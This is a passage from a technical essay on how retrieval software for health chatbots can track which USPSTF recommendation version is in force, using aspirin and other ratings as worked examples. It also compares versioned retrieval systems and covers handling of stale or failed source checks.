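| Successor | Link in the banner | No | `relatedArtifact`, type "successor" |
| Date last checked | The user must record it | The user must record it | No dedicated field |

The data service is good for finding the ratings that apply to a particular person, such as a pregnant 36-year-old who doesn't smoke. But it has no field showing which rating replaced another, so a program that downloads the current ratings every week has to compare each download with the previous one to detect that a rating has been removed.

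The USPSTF website covers history better. It links the old aspirin page to its replacement, and the 2022 statement names the 2016 one as the version it replaces. The home page also separates published recommendations from those in progress. But this information is written for human readers, so somebody has to turn it into entries.

FHIR can store nearly all the necessary information, including the dates between which a recommendation applies (`effectivePeriod`). But its only status codes are draft, active, retired and unknown, so "under update" needs a separate note, and "retired" could mean either that the task force replaced a rating or that it dropped the topic.

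The web page for the 2016 aspirin statement is dated 11 April, but the USPSTF's *U.S. Preventive Services Task Force Publishes Final Recommendation Statement on Aspirin Use* (2016) announces publication on 12 April. Software that identifies statements by date could therefore store this one twice. The `gradeVer` field is meant to show which definition of a letter grade applies, but the sample reply in AHRQ's instructions lists only two definitions for C, and neither is the one in use since July 2012. The sample may be abridged, but a developer who copied it would misread every current C.

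For the task force alone, which has fewer than 150 current recommendations, a person could keep the records by hand.

### The selection procedure

With the records in place, software can choose a rating in five steps.

1. Match the issuer, topic and population. Use the person's age and health on the date asked about.
2. Exclude drafts.
3. Take the version in force on the date asked about. Its issue date must be on or before that date, and its successor, if it has one, must have come later.
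4. Look for a pending update. If there is one, keep the rating and mention the update.
5. For a question about the present, look at the date last checked. If the check is too old, consult the source again, and return to step 1 if anything has changed.

AHRQ suggests refreshing its data about once a week, so seven days is a sensible limit for step 5. A program can use the service's Last-Modified and ETag HTTP headers to find out whether the data have changed without downloading everything again, and a reply that nothing has changed still counts as a check.

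If no record is left after step 3, the software should report that the task force has no rating in force for that person, and should not return the most recent old one. For example, in 2016 the task force rated aspirin I for a healthy 45-year-old whose ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease was below 10 percent. The 2022 statement replaced that rating, but it grades aspirin for 45-year-olds only if they are at higher risk.

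### The aspirin records at work

Suppose the healthy 72-year-old asks about starting aspirin on 1 December 2026. Three records match.

| Version | Population | Grade | Status | Issue date | Successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 70 or older | I | Final | 11 April 2016 | Statement of 26 April 2022 |
| 2021 | 60 or older | D | Draft | 12 October 2021 | Statement of 26 April 2022 |
| 2022 | 60 or older | D | Final | 26 April 2022 | None |

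Step 2 removes the 2021 draft. Step 3 removes the 2016 rating, which ended on 26 April 2022, and leaves the D rating. In this example, the task force's list of work in progress doesn't include aspirin, so there is no update to mention. The last check was on 20 November, 11 days earlier, so the software checks the source again, finds no change and enters the new date. The chatbot can now report the D rating.

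Next, a lawyer asks what the task force advised in 2018 for a healthy 72-year-old. The draft and the 2022 statement didn't exist yet, so only the 2016 record applies, and the correct answer is an I rating. The answer should add that the task force replaced this rating in 2022, so the reader doesn't mistake it for current advice.

If the 72-year-old asks what the advice was for *her* in 2018, the record for ages 60 to 69 applies, because she was about 64 then. Its rating is C for people whose ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease was at least 10 percent. A question about "2022" is ambiguous because the rating changed that April, so the answer should give both versions with their dates.

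Software should do this date arithmetic and give the model the result, because even large models seldom work out from dates alone that a document has lapsed. Putting the end date in a table may also help a little. Llama 3.1 70B switched correctly in all 50 cases when Ahmed and colleagues stated the date in a small table, compared with 47 when they stated it in a sentence. This difference could be chance, but a version record is easy to print as a table anyway.

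### Why similarity search can't choose the version

Most retrieval software begins with a similarity search. It converts each passage into an embedding, a long list of numbers, so that passages on similar subjects get similar lists. It converts the question the same way and returns the passages whose lists are closest to the question's list.

Xu (2026), in *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, gives the example of a company policy that changes a limit from 30 days to 60. A question about the limit matches both versions almost equally well, so the search has no basis for ranking the new one first.

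The two aspirin ratings have the same problem, since both concern starting low-dose aspirin to prevent a first heart attack or stroke in older adults. A question from a 72-year-old may even be closer to the 2016 I statement, which mentions 70, than to the 2022 D recommendation, which mentions 60. Adding "current" to the question could favor the 2016 statement further, because it begins with "The current evidence" and the 2022 recommendation doesn't contain the word.

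A better embedding wouldn't solve this, because the similarity score depends on the question and the passage, and a different document ended the 2016 rating.

### Two systems that track versions

Huwiler, Stockinger and Fürst (2025) built VersionRAG, a retrieval system that stores the order of a document's versions and the changes between them. A language model first classifies each question as being about content, a list of versions or a change. For a question about one version, the system searches only that version's text.

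They tested it on 100 questions about 34 software documents. One question was how stable a particular function is in version 15.14.0 of Node.js, a program for running JavaScript code. An ordinary search returned conflicting passages from three versions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. GraphRAG, the second method, links the concepts that documents mention but doesn't track versions.

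| Model | Ordinary retrieval | GraphRAG | VersionRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 58 | 64 | 90 |
| GPT-4o mini | 53 | 57 | 79 |
| Llama 3 8B | 47 | 43 | 55 |

VersionRAG with the DeepSeek model correctly answered all 20 questions about the content of a specific version, while ordinary retrieval answered 11. VersionRAG was weaker at detecting changes that no changelog mentioned, with 6 of 10 correct, but neither of the other two methods got more than one.

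The result is good evidence for storing versions explicitly, but the system would need more work to suit the task force's ratings. Huwiler and colleagues note that it can't match calendar dates to versions and may fail on documents whose versions have dates instead of numbers. The task force's statements have only dates. Patients also don't name a version when they ask a question. The test didn't include medical guidelines, and therefore didn't include I statements.

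The quality of the stored records also limited the accuracy of the answers. When Huwiler and colleagues used the weakest model to build the index and the strongest to answer, accuracy was 74 percent instead of 90. This is another reason to have a person enter, or at least check, the task force's records.

Xu's proposal, SmartVector, attaches extra information to each passage's embedding, including the dates between which the passage is valid, a link to the passage that replaces it and a confidence score. It ranks passages by a weighted sum of similarity, time, confidence and links to other passages. Xu tested it on 60 invented company policies with four versions each, some accompanied by a false rumor from a chat channel. The table gives percentages; "stale" is the share of questions about the latest value whose top result was an outdated version.

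| Ranking method | Correct, latest value | Correct, value on a past date | Stale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity only | 50.0 | 1.7 | 35.0 |
| Similarity and time | 60.0 | 71.7 | 6.7 |
| All four signals | 53.3 | 70.0 | 13.3 |

Nearly all of the improvement came from using time, and the simpler method did better than the full one on every measure. Removing only the confidence score from the full method cut the stale share to 1.7 percent. These results come from one synthetic collection with a basic word-matching search, and they don't cover I statements or any other medical rating.

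The default settings would also do real harm to guideline ratings. While a passage is valid, its time score is

time score = 2^(−age in days / 30)

and once it has expired, the score is fixed at 0.05. Taken literally, this means that a valid passage scores lower than an expired one after about 130 days. In December 2026 the 2022 aspirin statement would have a time score of practically zero, and the 2016 statement would have 0.05. In Xu's test a new version appeared every 40 to 90 days, so few versions had to last that long. Task force ratings often last six years or more. Operators can change the settings, but for this purpose it would be simpler to keep the validity dates and successor links and drop the decay.

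### A good copy still ages

Retrieval from medical guidelines can work very well when the copy being searched is new. In *Grounding Large Language Models in Clinical Evidence*, Lewis, Thio and colleagues (2025) built a retrieval system for the guidelines of NICE, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which advises the health service in England. They downloaded NICE's documents on 16 July 2025 and divided 300 guidelines into 10,195 passages. The system ranked the right passage first for 81 percent of 7,901 test questions and in the top ten for 99.1 percent.

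Seven clinicians scored GPT-4.1's answers to 70 questions at 98.7 percent for accuracy and on average considered one answer unsafe. The answers they considered unsafe mostly left out details, such as part of the criteria for cancer screening.

None of these scores would show that the copy was outdated. A language model wrote the retrieval questions from the stored passages, so the right passage was always in the collection. Another measure, faithfulness, is the share of an answer's claims that the source text supports, so an answer can score perfectly while repeating a superseded guideline. By December 2026 the copy would be more than 16 months old, and anyone who used it without updates would miss every change NICE had made since the copy was made.

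Lewis and colleagues point out that operators can add new guidelines without rebuilding the system, but they didn't test an update. When an operator adds a new version, they also have to record that it replaces the old one, because if the old one stays searchable, the system will choose between them by similarity to the query.

Searching the live website avoids relying on an aging copy, but Claude Sonnet 4 scored 88 percent for faithfulness when it searched NICE's site, compared with 99 percent when it received passages from the stored copy. A stored copy with frequent checks seems the better compromise, at least for a collection this size.

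### Age limits and successor links

A simpler rule would be to discard anything more than five years old. The rule matches the task force's own target for updates, but it fails badly on the ratings discussed earlier. In December 2026 it would keep the 2022 aspirin rating and the 2024 rating on iron deficiency in pregnancy. It would remove these, all of which were in force in November 2026:

- lung cancer screening (B, 2021);
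- screening for vitamin D deficiency (I, 2021);
- questions about drug use for adults (B, 2020) and for adolescents (I, 2020);
- scoliosis screening (I, 2018);
- high-dose vitamin D and calcium against fractures in postmenopausal women (I, 2018).

The last case is the worst. An age limit would delete the rating in force but keep the draft D on fractures, which dates from December 2024, so a chatbot would find only the draft. The same rule would have dropped the 2016 aspirin statement in April 2021, a year before the task force replaced it. The interruption of 2025 and 2026 makes an age limit even less suitable, since more ratings will reach five years old without a review.

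Following successor links gives the correct rating in all these cases. The 2018 fracture ratings have no final successor, so they remain current, and the draft appears as a pending update. The 2016 aspirin rating remains current until 26 April 2022, when its successor replaces it.

Someone has to enter each link, and if nobody does, the old rating still appears to be in force. Topics also merge and change names. The 2016 aspirin statement replaced two earlier ones, from 2007 on colorectal cancer and 2009 on cardiovascular disease, and a program that allowed only one link per statement would miss one of them. Age is still useful for finding missed links. A person could check every record older than five years for a successor, without deleting any of them.

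### Wording the answer

An answer should name the issuer, the year, the population and the date of the last check, and should rule out the most likely misunderstanding. For the 72-year-old, it could read:

> In April 2022 the US Preventive Services Task Force recommended against starting daily low-dose aspirin to prevent a first heart attack or stroke at age 60 or older (grade D). This was still its latest final advice when checked on 1 December 2026. The recommendation applies to people with no known cardiovascular disease and no raised risk of bleeding. It doesn't mean people who already take aspirin should stop; they should ask their doctor.

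The last part matters because, according to the USPSTF, someone who started aspirin earlier because of high risk may gain more from continuing than a person of the same age would gain from starting. Its modeling suggests that people already taking it might consider stopping at around 75.

An I statement needs a different warning. For screening for vitamin D deficiency, the answer could be:

> In April 2021 the US Preventive Services Task Force found too little evidence to judge whether testing adults without symptoms does more good than harm. That was still its latest final rating when checked on 1 December 2026. This rating is not advice for or against the test.

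A dated statement in the past tense, such as "in April 2021 the task force found too little evidence", stays true wherever someone copies it, including into a later model's training data.

The software can fill in the grade, dates and population from the version record, leaving the model to explain them. This prevents the model from attaching the right date to the wrong grade. It also helps vendors who present the USPSTF's work meet the data service's requirement to reproduce the text word for word and cite it. A chatbot could quote the recommendation exactly and add its explanation separately.

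### When a rating changes

The operator should rerun a set of test questions whenever a new final statement is published. The questions need to cover everyone whose answer might change and some people whose answer shouldn't. For aspirin, the set might include the following questions, in which "raised risk" means a ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease of at least 10 percent.

| Question | Correct before 26 April 2022 | Correct since then |
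|---|---|---|
| Healthy, 72: should I start? | I | D |
| Healthy, 64, raised risk: should I start? | C | D |
| Healthy, 55, raised risk: should I start? | B | C |
| Healthy, 45, raised risk: should I start? | I | C |
| Healthy, 45, lower risk: should I start? | I | No rating in force |
| What was the advice in 2018 for a healthy 72-year-old? | I | I, since replaced |
| I'm 75 and already take aspirin: what is my grade? | None; the grades cover starting | None; the grades cover starting |

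The operator should count answers that give the old rating separately from other errors, because the two need different repairs. If the chatbot still gives an I rating for the 72-year-old, the operator should check which passage the software retrieved. An old passage suggests that a successor link is missing. If the passage is correct, the model either misinterpreted it or didn't use it. If the answer about 2018 has changed to a D, someone has probably overwritten the old record instead of adding a new one.

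Saved answers, summaries and written rules can also contain the old rating. If each one lists the version records it relies on, a maintainer can find all the affected items when a newer record replaces one of those records. Testing only the chatbot may miss the old rating in a leaflet that the same organization generated in 2021.

### When the source can't be reached

Checks will fail fairly often. Ahmed and colleagues tried to archive the official web pages behind their 87 medical questions, but automated capture worked for only 39. The other 48 pages were unavailable or blocked the software. The task force's app, which clinicians use to look up ratings, also needs an internet connection to update its data, according to AHRQ's *USPSTF Prevention TaskForce*.

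If a check fails, the software can use its stored record and show the date of the last successful check: "This was the latest final advice on 20 November 2026; the task force's website could not be reached today." For a question about aspirin, an 11-day-old record is very unlikely to be wrong. If the last check was a year ago, the software should display that prominently and link to the task force's page. The chatbot shouldn't answer from the model's memory without saying so, because the reader would have no date to judge the answer by.

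A failed check can also look like a successful one. Since March 2021 the data service has required an access key. If a request lacks one, AHRQ returns a complete recommendation record with grade A for men and women aged 0 to 100, but the title and text are a message about needing a key. A program that read only the grade and age range would record that the task force strongly recommends something for everyone, including the 72-year-old. Software should test a reply before storing it, for example by confirming that it contains roughly the expected number of recommendations and a few known titles. If the reply fails the test, the software should leave the old record and its check date unchanged.
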